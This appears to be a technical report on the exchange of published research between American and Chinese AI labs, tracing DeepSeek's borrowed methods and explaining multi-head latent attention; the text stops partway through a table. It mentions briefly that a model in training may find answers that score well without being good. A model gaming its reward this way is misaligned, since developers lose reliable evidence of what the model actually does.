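# Two-way flow of published AI research between American and Chinese laboratories

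## What crosses the border when a laboratory publishes

Laboratories in the United States and China build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, partly from methods that other laboratories have published. At first the exchange ran mainly one way, with Chinese developers adopting methods published by American and European groups. Since 2024 Western developers (those in the United States, Canada, Europe and allied countries) have also adopted methods from China. The two best known come from DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou. Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs to generate text, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) trains a model by comparing its answers with one another. This exchange continues while the American and Chinese governments treat AI as part of their strategic competition, so some people ask whether researchers should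 publish less.

### What a laboratory can release

A research paper sets out a method and the experiments behind it. A reader with enough engineers and chips can rebuild the method from the paper, though papers often omit the settings that make it work at full scale. A technical report covers a whole model, including its architecture, the amount of training text and the stages of training. Few technical reports go through peer review, and readers have to take many of the numbers on trust. DeepSeek, for instance, put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.6 million. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies alleged that DeepSeek could understate that cost because it had trained on the outputs of American models. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

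Code removes much of the guesswork by specifying details that prose leaves vague. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and a model whose weights anyone can download is "open-weight". Whoever has the weights can run the model, train it further and study its layout, but cannot recover the training data or procedure from them. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, used such releases to compare ten architectures from January and February 2026. Weights also let others check a developer's claims. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud chips in April 2026. CAISI (2026) reported that it reproduced the company's own score on a science test before turning to tests that DeepSeek had not chosen.

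These releases need not arrive together. The Beijing company Moonshot began selling access to its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 through an API, which lets customers send text to a model on the developer's own machines. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot announced the model in a post that listed benchmark gains, but it published no technical report. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could therefore check the figures in the meantime. Even so, a rival can learn from a benchmark score alone that the result is within reach.

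A few developers also publish their training data. In *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, Lambert (2026) recommends the reports on the Pythia and Olmo models as examples of fully open work, and advises treating openness as a matter of degree that depends on licences, data access and the cost of running a model.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, requires access to a model but no publication, so a laboratory that stopped publishing papers would still be exposed to it. The American agencies' complaint against DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies concerns distillation.

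### Transformers, experts and rewards

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, and in each layer a step called attention moves information between tokens. Attention gives every token three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, the layer multiplies its query with the key of each token *j* up to and including *i*, turns the results into proportions that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions:

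output*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* a*ᵢⱼ* v*ⱼ*, where a*ᵢⱼ* = softmax*ⱼ*(q*ᵢ* · k*ⱼ* / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and softmax is the function that produces the proportions. Because every token is compared with every earlier one, the number of these products grows with the square of the text's length.

A model writes one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. Developers therefore store them in a key-value (KV) cache instead of recomputing them at each step. If a model has 60 layers, each with 64 attention heads (parallel copies of the calculation above), and its keys and values have 128 numbers each, it stores 2 × 60 × 64 × 128 numbers for every token. That is about 983,000 numbers, or roughly 2 megabytes at two bytes apiece. A text of 100,000 tokens then fills almost 200 gigabytes, more than the 141 gigabytes of memory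 on one Nvidia H200 chip, and Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts a million tokens. Much published Chinese research aims to reduce this memory use. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories looked for a more efficient form of attention because they had less computing power, while American ones at first spent more on an inefficient one.

Between the attention steps, each token's vector passes through an ordinary neural network. In a mixture of experts (MoE), developers replace this network with many smaller ones, called experts, and add a router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the top few. The layer's output is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, weighted by the router's scores. The model can therefore have many parameters but use only a fraction of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion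 parameters and uses 22 billion at a time, a little over nine per cent. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total. This design reduces computation, but the memory must still hold every expert, and training goes badly if the router keeps sending most tokens to the same few.

A model is first trained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model writes answers to a set of problems, a scorer gives each answer a reward, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so. For mathematics the scorer may simply check the final number, and for code it may run tests. Because a reward of 0.6 is excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one, the update uses the reward minus a baseline, an estimate of what the model would normally score on that problem. A common older method trains a second network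 to estimate the baseline, while GRPO calculates it from the model's other answers to the same problem. Reinforcement learning now accounts for much of the difference between one model and the next. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3, and Moonshot, as summarised by Maier, attributes its gains mainly to substantially more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

### Who publishes, and how much

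The strongest American models are closed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's London-based AI laboratory) sell access to their GPT, Claude and Gemini models but do not release the weights. OpenAI and Google do publish the weights of some less capable models, including gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Google's smaller Gemma models. Meta argued publicly for open weights in 2024, with its Llama 3 models. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the leading American open-weight model by December 2026 came from Amazon. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that the others train on, publishes the weights of its Nemotron models and much of their training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, is the most open of the group. It publishes the weights, code and data for its Olmo models, but these are far behind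 the frontier.

Chinese laboratories commonly give away their best model, or one close to it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, which makes the GLM models) all do so. The terms vary. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, classes the weights of Z.ai's GLM-4.6 as unrestricted and those of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as open for restricted use. In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3-235B-A22B for download but kept the larger Qwen3-Max behind an API. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has tended to keep its strongest models for its own services while publishing papers and some smaller models.

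The number of developers is also lopsided. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. An American paper therefore has many competent readers in China, any of whom may use it and publish the improvement.

### The gap in late 2026

On 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the American frontier. The figure comes from Raschka, who used the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which allows comparison of models from different years. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had been the first proprietary model to reach, 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 points and was 177 days behind the frontier,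 so China led in open-weight models by about three months.

A lag of this kind depends on which release date is used. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released, but 52 days behind when it became available on the API twelve days earlier. The method also leaves out Chinese models without public weights, which might narrow the gap if included, and models that laboratories on either side have built but not released, which might move it in either direction.

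The choice of tests probably matters more. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in its report of 1 May 2026. It used a statistical model from educational testing, which predicts the chance of success from the difference between an AI model's ability and a task's difficulty, and fitted it to 35 AI models and 16 benchmarks to give each AI model one score. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. On DeepSeek's own selection of benchmarks, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. Much of the disagreement comes from tests that developers cannot see in advance. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74 per cent and GPT-5.5 solved 81 per cent. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44 and 78.

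Others have found the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that drew on 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Barry put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the leading open model (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

A lag of 93 days is probably towards the short end, although the gap seems to have narrowed. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023, and never by less than four. On the same index, open-weight models of any origin have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Some press reports described a much smaller gap, or none, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026)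 cited Kimi's win over the best American models in a front-end coding test. Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026), published in the Alibaba-owned *South China Morning Post*, said the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights were released.

None of these figures measures how much of Chinese capability comes from reading Western papers. A lag is the net result of every factor, including chips, talent and data. The forum writer tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that derives from the United States, and ask what the gap would become if American companies slowed down. Under the American part they list smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments,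 espionage, returning staff and help from American models, but not published research.

### A safety paper with readers in both countries

A safety researcher may have to decide whether to publish work that could also make models more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them motivated by safety, showed how to train a system from people's judgements of its behaviour. The technique later helped turn raw text predictors into usable chatbots. In this report, a spillover is a gain in AI capabilities from research with some other purpose.

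A spillover is easy to overstate, because a developer who uses a paper might have managed without it. Counterfactual uplift is how much sooner the developer reaches a capability with the publication than it would have by finding the same result itself or obtaining it elsewhere.

Some people also care which country's developers a paper helps. The chairmen who introduced the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report on Chinese models likened those models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which spread through American infrastructure because it was cheap and worked, and then cost billions of dollars to remove. The chairmen were concerned with dependence on Chinese products and the extraction of capabilities from American ones, and a safety paper involves neither. But anyone who shares their view that Chinese models advance the interests of a rival state has a reason to mind more when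 a paper helps DeepSeek than when it helps Google. A foreign-competitor weight expresses this concern as a multiplier on uplift to the rival country's developers, where a weight of 1 treats both countries alike.

Suppose an American researcher publishes a method for monitoring a model's reasoning, and the method also makes reinforcement learning more efficient. With the paper, an American developer reaches some capability in June instead of August. A Chinese developer reaches it in September. Working alone, the Chinese developer would have needed until December, but another group was about to publish nearly the same technique, which would have brought that date forward to October. The counterfactual uplift is therefore two months for the American developer and one for the Chinese developer. If the Chinese uplift has a weight of 1, the spillover is 2 + 1 = 3 months. If it has a weight of 3,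 the spillover is 2 + (3 × 1) = 5.

If the researcher forgets the other group and credits the paper with the full three months in China, the total at a weight of 3 is 11 months. In this invented case, that mistake about the counterfactual adds six months to the total, while tripling the weight added two. The total also leaves out the paper's safety benefit and return flow, which is the gain to American developers if the Chinese developer improves on the trick and publishes the result.

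## How Chinese developers built on Western publications

DeepSeek usually names the papers it drew on, which makes it a good case for tracing what Chinese developers took from Western papers. It published the report on its first general language model, DeepSeek LLM, in January 2024. *DeepSeek* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's sizes as 7 billion and 67 billion parameters and its training text as 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek wrote that the detailed design largely followed LLaMA, a model family Meta had released in February 2023.

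### LLaMA as a template

A layer of DeepSeek LLM performs the same steps in the same order as a layer of LLaMA. Both models rescale each token's vector before a calculation instead of after it. Both use the same gated type of feed-forward network (the ordinary network between attention steps), and both track word order with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which researchers at a Chinese company had published in 2021. DeepSeek made modest changes. Its larger model has 95 layers, compared with 80 in Meta's nearest equivalent, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. DeepSeek also lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, in a few steps instead of along a smooth curve. This made it easier to extend a finished run with more data.

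Meta invented little of the template. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, points out that LLaMA combined choices from earlier papers, as Meta acknowledged. The gated network, for example, comes from a 2020 paper by Noam Shazeer of Google. Meta showed that the combination worked at up to 65 billion parameters. A Chinese developer could have collected the same parts from the same papers, but would have needed trial runs to learn which of the many published alternatives to ignore. LLaMA therefore probably saved DeepSeek some months of experiments, but it is harder to argue that DeepSeek would have lacked a capability without it.

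Alibaba's Qwen models also resemble Llama. Türkoğlu compared their code with Llama's in the Hugging Face transformers library, a public collection of model implementations. Qwen3's attention code differs by an extra normalisation of the queries and keys, which takes two added lines and two changed ones, and by an optional switch that is off by default. Alibaba credits the normalisation to a 2023 paper. Counting models from all countries, 47 architectures in the library reuse blocks of Llama's code, more than reuse any other model's. That total is partly due to the library's maintainers, who since about 2024 have written new models as edits of old ones. Türkoğlu also warns that shared code is weak evidence about design, because changing two lines can matter a great deal in training.

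### Google's experts, cut smaller

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest DeepSeek LLM, and uses 37 billion of them for each token (DeepSeek, 2024). It is still based on Google's transformer architecture, whose inventors had shown in translation tests that attention could replace the slower word-by-word networks of the time. DeepSeek replaced the original attention with its own multi-head latent attention. It also replaced the feed-forward network with a mixture of experts in all but the first three of V3's 61 layers.

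Google had done most of the work of fitting experts into transformers. In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) put experts in every other layer of a translation model and sent each token to at most two of them. They capped the number of tokens each expert could take, and a token skipped the layer if both its chosen experts were full. Their largest model had 600 billion parameters and trained in four days on 2,048 of Google's own chips. It was 16 times the size of their 37.5-billion-parameter version but took only 3.6 times as much computation to train.

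A year later, another Google team simplified the routing in *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) by sending each token to only one expert. They found that quality held up, although earlier researchers had thought a router could learn only by comparing at least two experts for each token. Their models trained up to seven times faster than an ordinary transformer that did the same amount of computation per token.

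Both teams had to stop the router from sending most tokens to a few favourites. They added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. In the Switch version, with N experts, it is

penalty = α · N · Σ*ᵢ* f*ᵢ* P*ᵢ*

where f*ᵢ* is the share of tokens that expert *i* receives, P*ᵢ* is the average probability that the router gives it, and α sets the strength. Suppose there are four experts, one of which takes 70 per cent of the tokens and an average probability of 0.4, while the other three take 10 per cent and 0.2 each. The sum is 0.7 × 0.4 + 3 × (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.34, so the penalty is 1.36α. An even split would give α. Training reduces the penalty by moving probability away from the busy expert.

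DeepSeek first changed the experts themselves. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued that with only 8 or 16 experts, each has to handle too many unrelated kinds of text. They split every expert into smaller ones and activated proportionally more of them, which leaves the computation unchanged but allows many more combinations. Choosing 2 experts from 16 allows 120 combinations, while splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 from 64 allows 4,426,165,368. Dai and colleagues also set aside a shared expert that processes every token, so that the others need not each store common knowledge. They credit the prototype of the shared expert to a 2022 paper by Samyam Rajbhandari and colleagues at Microsoft, though Microsoft had adopted it for engineering reasons.

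DeepSeek tested its mixture-of-experts design, DeepSeekMoE, by training five models on the same 100 billion tokens. One used Hash Layer, a 2021 Facebook design that assigns tokens to experts by a fixed rule instead of a learned router.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Prediction loss (lower is better) | TriviaQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.2 billion | 0.2 billion | 2.060 | 4.9% |
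| Hash Layer | 2.0 billion | 0.2 billion | 1.932 | 6.5% |
| Switch Transformer | 2.0 billion | 0.2 billion | 1.881 | 8.9% |
| GShard | 2.0 billion | 0.3 billion | 1.867 | 10.2% |
| DeepSeekMoE | 2.0 billion | 0.3 billion | 1.808 | 16.6% |

GShard needed experts one and a half times as large to match DeepSeekMoE's loss. The comparison is fair in that the data, settings and total size are the same. But DeepSeek built every baseline itself, and Google had designed GShard for translation, so a team with a stake in GShard might have got better results from it. The advantage carried over to a larger scale, where a DeepSeekMoE model with 16 billion parameters roughly matched DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter ordinary model using about 40 per cent of the computation, although it did worse on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (45.0 against 48.2).

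### Balancing without the penalty

Dai and colleagues still used Google's penalty to balance the load. The penalty pushes a token away from a busy expert even when that expert would handle it best, so a strong penalty harms prediction, while a weak one lets the load become uneven. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes the same conflict between balance and specialisation. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, identify a separate weakness in the formula. If the router's average probabilities are equal, the penalty takes its minimum value however unevenly the tokens are distributed. In the example above, setting every P*ᵢ* to 0.25 lowers the penalty to α even though one expert still takes 70 per cent of the tokens.

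In August 2024, Wang, Gao and colleagues at DeepSeek proposed a way to do without the penalty in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*. They gave each expert a bias *bᵢ*, which starts at zero. The router picks the experts with the highest *sᵢ* + *bᵢ*, where *sᵢ* is the expert's ordinary score for the token, but weights their outputs by *sᵢ* alone. After each training batch, the software counts the tokens each expert received. It lowers the bias by 0.001 for experts that received more than the average and raises it by 0.001 for those that received less.

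Suppose a token can go to one more expert, and expert A scores 0.62 while expert B scores 0.60. If A is overloaded and B underloaded in every batch, the bias adjustments shrink the gap by 0.002 each time, and after eleven batches the token goes to B. The bias changes the choice without adding a term to the training objective, so it adds no gradient of its own to the rest of the network.

With the penalty, the busiest expert in a model with 1 billion parameters received on average 72 per cent more tokens than an equal share, compared with 4 per cent more with the biases. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, fell only slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50 in this model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in one with 3 billion parameters.

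DeepSeek repeated the comparison on a model with 229 billion parameters before adopting the biases in V3. Scores rose from 70.7 to 74.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 40.2 to 46.3 on the programming test HumanEval, while MMLU fell by about a point. In another experiment, DeepSeek kept a penalty but calculated it over a whole batch instead of within each text. The loss was 2.253, the same as with the biases, against 2.258 for the penalty within each text. So the improvement seems to come from letting a single text, such as a long program, use some experts heavily. A developer could have achieved it by applying Google's formula to whole batches. V3 still uses that formula within each text as a safeguard against extreme cases, with α at 0.0001, a hundredth of the value in Switch Transformers.

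DeepSeek-V3 has 256 small experts and one shared expert in each mixture-of-experts layer. The load on the experts stayed even enough during training that no token had to skip a layer. In GShard, tokens skipped a layer when the experts chosen for them were already full.

### The rest of V3's training

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. DeepSeek's V3 uses AdamW, which Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter of the University of Freiburg published in 2017. The older Adam optimiser divides each parameter's update by a running measure of how large its recent updates have been. Developers also shrink all parameters slightly at every step, to discourage the model from memorising its data. Adam applied the same division to this shrinkage, which made it uneven across parameters. Loshchilov and Hutter applied the shrinkage separately, and their models did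 better on new data. DeepSeek's only change was to store the two running averages that AdamW needs for every parameter in 16 bits instead of 32, and it saw no loss of performance. For 671 billion parameters, that reduces the averages from about 5.4 terabytes to 2.7.

Even 2.7 terabytes is far more than one chip can hold. Chips that train copies of a model on different text would ordinarily each keep a full set of averages. Microsoft's ZeRO method, published in 2020 by a team that again included Rajbhandari, divides the averages among the chips instead. DeepSeek used the simplest version, ZeRO-1, and combined it with GShard's practice of placing different experts on different chips. With the experts spread out this way, moving tokens between machines took about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek therefore designed DualPipe, a schedule that feeds text through the chips from both ends so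 that communication for one portion happens during computation for another. Wang and Kantarcioglu cite later work that found the two-way feeding unnecessary, though the overlap is useful.

DeepSeek made more changes when it adopted 8-bit training. Researchers at IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia, among others, had already shown that networks could learn with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 16-bit ones and in theory double the speed of the main calculations. But few groups had tried this on a very large language model. Eight bits allow only 256 values, so software scales each set of numbers so that the largest fits the available range. If a whole matrix shares one scale, a single extreme value can cause small ones to be rounded to zero. DeepSeek used a separate scale for every 128 intermediate results and for every 128-by-128 square of weights.

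DeepSeek also found that Nvidia's H800 chips kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products. In one test with long sums, this produced errors of up to nearly 2 per cent. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 terms. In trials on two models of different sizes, each trained on about 1 trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss from 16-bit training.

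DeepSeek adopted fill-in-the-middle training, which OpenAI researchers published in 2022, almost unchanged. The method splits a document into a beginning, a middle and an end, then moves the middle to the last position. A model trained to predict the next token then learns to fill gaps, which is useful for editing code. The OpenAI researchers found that this did not harm ordinary prediction. DeepSeek used the method on a tenth of V3's documents. The V3 report cites DeepSeek's own earlier coding model for the finding that ordinary prediction does not suffer, and it does not cite the OpenAI paper, so a count of V3's borrowed methods based on its references would miss this one.

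### Methods that began in safety research

OpenAI and DeepMind researchers demonstrated the technique of learning from human judgements in 2017, and OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper made it a standard procedure for language models. People first write examples of good answers, which the model imitates. They then compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce answers with higher predicted scores. As Türkoğlu notes, OpenAI tested the result by having people compare the new model's answers with those of the model it started from.

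V3's later training followed the same outline. DeepSeek assembled 1.5 million example answers. For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, an earlier DeepSeek model drafted the answers and human annotators checked them. DeepSeek then used rules to score answers wherever a rule could determine correctness, as in much of mathematics and programming. Elsewhere it used a reward model built from V3 and trained on preference data. It included written reasoning in that data to make the reward model harder to exploit, since a model in training may find answers that score well without being good. DeepSeek optimised V3 with its own method, GRPO. It names no source for the idea of a reward model, probably because every large developer used one by 2024.

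Anthropic published constitutional AI in 2022 as a way to make a chatbot harmless with fewer human labels. Its researchers wrote a list of principles. A model criticised and revised its own answers using these principles, then judged which of two answers followed them better. Those judgements replaced human ones in training the reward model.

DeepSeek cites Anthropic's constitutional AI paper in its report on V3. For questions that no fixed rule can mark, it used "the constitutional AI approach", with V3's own judgements, combined by voting, as feedback. It reports "notable alignment effects" and says that the method significantly improved V3's performance in subjective evaluations. DeepSeek did not publish the principles it used, or a comparison of V3 trained with and without them. It did test V3 as a judge on RewardBench, which measures how often a model prefers the better of two answers.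 V3 scored 87.0 without voting and 89.6 with six votes, the latter slightly above the 88.7 of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These scores support the claim that V3 could judge answers well, but they don't measure how much training on its own judgements improved it.

The clearest spillover in V3 is DeepSeek's use of Anthropic's method for reducing harm to improve the model's general answers. Anthropic's paper may still have added little to what DeepSeek would have done without it. By 2024 it was common to have one model grade another, and two of the tests on which DeepSeek evaluated V3 used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. A laboratory that had never read the paper could have decided to turn such grades into rewards. The principles that DeepSeek chose may also have made V3 safer, which was the aim of Anthropic's method, but DeepSeek does not report whether they did.

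### What the papers did not supply

Thousands of people could read GShard when it appeared in June 2020, but most readers never built anything like it. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, published its version of the design three and a half years after GShard. Economists describe such differences in terms of absorptive capacity, which Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined in 1990 as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that firms acquire this ability largely through their own research, so a firm may have to spend heavily before it can use knowledge that is freely available.

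DeepSeek's expenses included a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips, on which training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours. The well-known cost of $5.6 million assumes that chips rent for $2 an hour and excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and trial runs. Those trials were substantial. Each of the two 229-billion-parameter models in the test of load balancing took about 2 per cent as much computation as V3, estimated roughly by multiplying active parameters by training tokens. DeepSeek had also tried its small experts in models of 2, 16, 145 and 236 billion parameters before it built V3, which has 671 billion.

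DeepSeek collected its own training text for V3, 14.8 trillion tokens, rather than taking it from a Western paper. It describes only in outline how it prepared the text. It raised the proportion of mathematics and code, added languages beyond English and Chinese, and removed repetition.

It is harder to estimate how much engineering skill contributed. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their training software from scratch. They used Nvidia's low-level instruction language to program the movement of tokens between chips, and dedicated 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to that job. Their workaround for imprecise 8-bit sums depended on measuring a fault in the particular chips they had. A less experienced competitor that had read the same papers would probably have gained less from them.

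A laboratory with high absorptive capacity can turn a publication into a better model within months, which increases the paper's uplift and so its estimated harm. But such a laboratory would also have been more likely to find the result without the paper, or to manage with a substitute, which reduces both. DeepSeek's work on load balancing suggests that the second effect can be strong, since its researchers found two different routes to the same improvement once they understood the problem.

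### Borrowing in 2026

DeepSeek-V4 keeps the small experts, the shared expert and the bias method. Its new attention mechanism is again DeepSeek's own design. DeepSeek (2026) reports that with a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs a tenth of the key-value cache of its predecessor, V3.2. V4's other additions come from a wider range of sources than the parts of V3 did.

DeepSeek switched from AdamW to Muon for most of the network. The American researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced this optimiser in 2024, and Moonshot adapted it for larger models in 2025. DeepSeek also adopted ByteDance's hyper-connections, which widen the channel that carries information from one layer to the next. It found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. It therefore required the matrices that mix the channel's parts to have non-negative entries, with each row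 and column adding to one, which prevents the mixing from amplifying the signal.

American work is still prominent in V4. The model uses attention sinks, which add a term to the softmax so that an attention head can give almost no weight to any token. DeepSeek credits these to a 2024 academic paper and to OpenAI, which had used them in its open-weight gpt-oss models. DeepSeek also trained specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then merged their abilities into the final model through on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and learns from the probabilities its teachers assign to them. For this method, DeepSeek cites a paper by researchers at Tsinghua University and Microsoft, and later work from Thinking Machines Lab, an American company.

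DeepSeek's V4 has experts in its first few layers and assigns tokens to them with a fixed rule from Facebook, the Hash Layer. In DeepSeek's comparison of January 2024, the Hash Layer had finished behind every other mixture of experts, including DeepSeek's own. DeepSeek also noticed at that time that the load in a model's first layer took especially long to balance, and it left that layer without experts. A fixed rule has no router to train, which may be why it suits the layers where a learned router had trouble.

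## Multi-head latent attention and who adopted it

Many of the techniques in DeepSeek-V3 came from Western papers, but DeepSeek designed the model's attention mechanism, multi-head latent attention (MLA). It introduced MLA in May 2024 in its report on the earlier V2 model. MLA addresses the size of the key-value (KV) cache, a problem Google researchers had been working on since 2019.

### How Google shrank the cache

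The cache grows with the length of the text and with the number of heads that have their own key and value. A large cache also slows the model down, because the chip has to read the whole cache from memory to write each token and does little arithmetic with each number it reads. Memory speed therefore becomes the main bottleneck, as Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*. They estimate that models' demand for memory grows by more than 1,000 per cent a year, while the capacity of the fast memory on AI chips grows by less than 50 per cent.

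Google's researchers reduced the number of separate keys and values. In 2019 Noam Shazeer proposed multi-query attention, in which every head keeps its own query but all heads share one key and one value. In 2023 Joshua Ainslie and colleagues published a compromise, grouped-query attention (GQA), in which each group of heads shares a key and a value. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) gives the cache sizes of three models with about 7 billion parameters. LLaMA, which has full attention, needs 512 kibibytes per token. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which use GQA, need 128 and 56.

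Researchers disagree about how much this sharing reduces quality. Raschka notes that Google's GQA paper and Meta's Llama 2 paper both reported that GQA was about as good as full attention. DeepSeek found a clear loss when it trained three models of about 7 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens each for its V2 report. On MMLU, the model with full attention scored 45.2, the one with GQA 41.2 and the one with multi-query attention 37.9. Google had converted models already trained with full attention, while DeepSeek trained its models from scratch, which may explain part of the difference.

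### One short vector per token

In MLA the heads do not share keys and values. The model stores a compressed vector from which each head can derive its own. Let h*ⱼ* be the vector that represents token *j* as it enters an attention layer. In DeepSeek-V3 it has 7,168 entries. The layer first multiplies it by a matrix D, the down-projection, which produces a "latent" vector of only 512 entries:

c*ⱼ* = D h*ⱼ*

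Each head then has two matrices of its own, the up-projections Uₖ and Uᵥ, which turn the latent vector into a key and a value of 128 entries each:

k*ⱼ* = Uₖ c*ⱼ* and v*ⱼ* = Uᵥ c*ⱼ*

The model learns all these matrices together in training. Strong compression is plausible because the keys and values are highly redundant. With 128 heads, they have 32,768 entries in total, but even full attention calculates all of them from the 7,168 entries of h*ⱼ*.

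Storing c*ⱼ* alone would save memory but waste time if the model had to rebuild every earlier token's keys and values whenever it wrote a new token. It can avoid this by changing the order of multiplication. To score token *j*, a head multiplies its query q with the key, and

q · (Uₖ c*ⱼ*) = (Uₖᵀ q) · c*ⱼ*

where Uₖᵀ is Uₖ with its rows and columns exchanged. On the right-hand side, the head transforms its query once, into a vector of 512 entries, and compares it directly with the stored latent vectors. The same trick works for the values. If a*ⱼ* is the proportion of attention that token *j* receives, then

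Σ*ⱼ* a*ⱼ* (Uᵥ c*ⱼ*) = Uᵥ (Σ*ⱼ* a*ⱼ* c*ⱼ*)

so the head can add up the latent vectors first and expand only the sum. Engineers say that the query and the output "absorb" the up-projections. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention*, set out the procedure in DeepSeek's published code as three steps: transform the queries, run attention on the cached vectors, and expand the result. Apart from rounding, the output is the same as if the model had rebuilt every key and value.

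During this procedure all 128 heads use the same stored vector, much as in multi-query attention, but each applies its own matrices to it. DeepSeek uses this mode only when the model is generating text. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the model works with full keys and values during training and while it reads a prompt. In both cases it processes many tokens at once, so reading from memory is less of a bottleneck.

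DeepSeek also compresses the queries to 1,536 entries to save memory during training. This does not shrink the cache, because queries are never stored there.

### A separate key for position

The trick fails if the keys carry position in the usual way. DeepSeek's models use RoPE, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's place in the text. Write R*ⱼ* for the rotation at position *j*. The score between a new token at position *i* and an earlier one at position *j* becomes

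(R*ᵢ* q) · (R*ⱼ* Uₖ c*ⱼ*) = (Uₖᵀ R*ᵢ₋ⱼ* q) · c*ⱼ*

The transformed query on the right now contains a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. A head would need a different transformed query for every earlier token, or 100,000 of them in a text of 100,000 tokens, and would lose the saving in computation.

DeepSeek's solution was to leave the compressed part unrotated and give position a small key of its own. The layer calculates 64 extra entries from h*ⱼ*, rotates them and stores them beside the latent vector. All heads share this position key. Each head adds 64 rotated entries to its query to match, and the score is

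[(Uₖᵀ q) · c*ⱼ* + qᴿ · kᴿ*ⱼ*] / √192

where qᴿ and kᴿ*ⱼ* are the rotated parts and 192 is the sum of 128 and 64. The cache therefore holds 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token and layer.

### How much memory it saves

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and 128 attention heads with 128 entries each. The table compares four attention designs in a model of that shape, assuming two bytes per number. Only the MLA row describes the real model.

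| Design | Numbers stored per token and layer | Cache for 100,000 tokens | Multiplications per number read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 32,768 | 400 GB | 1 |
| GQA with 8 groups | 2,048 | 25 GB | 16 |
| Multi-query attention | 256 | 3.1 GB | 128 |
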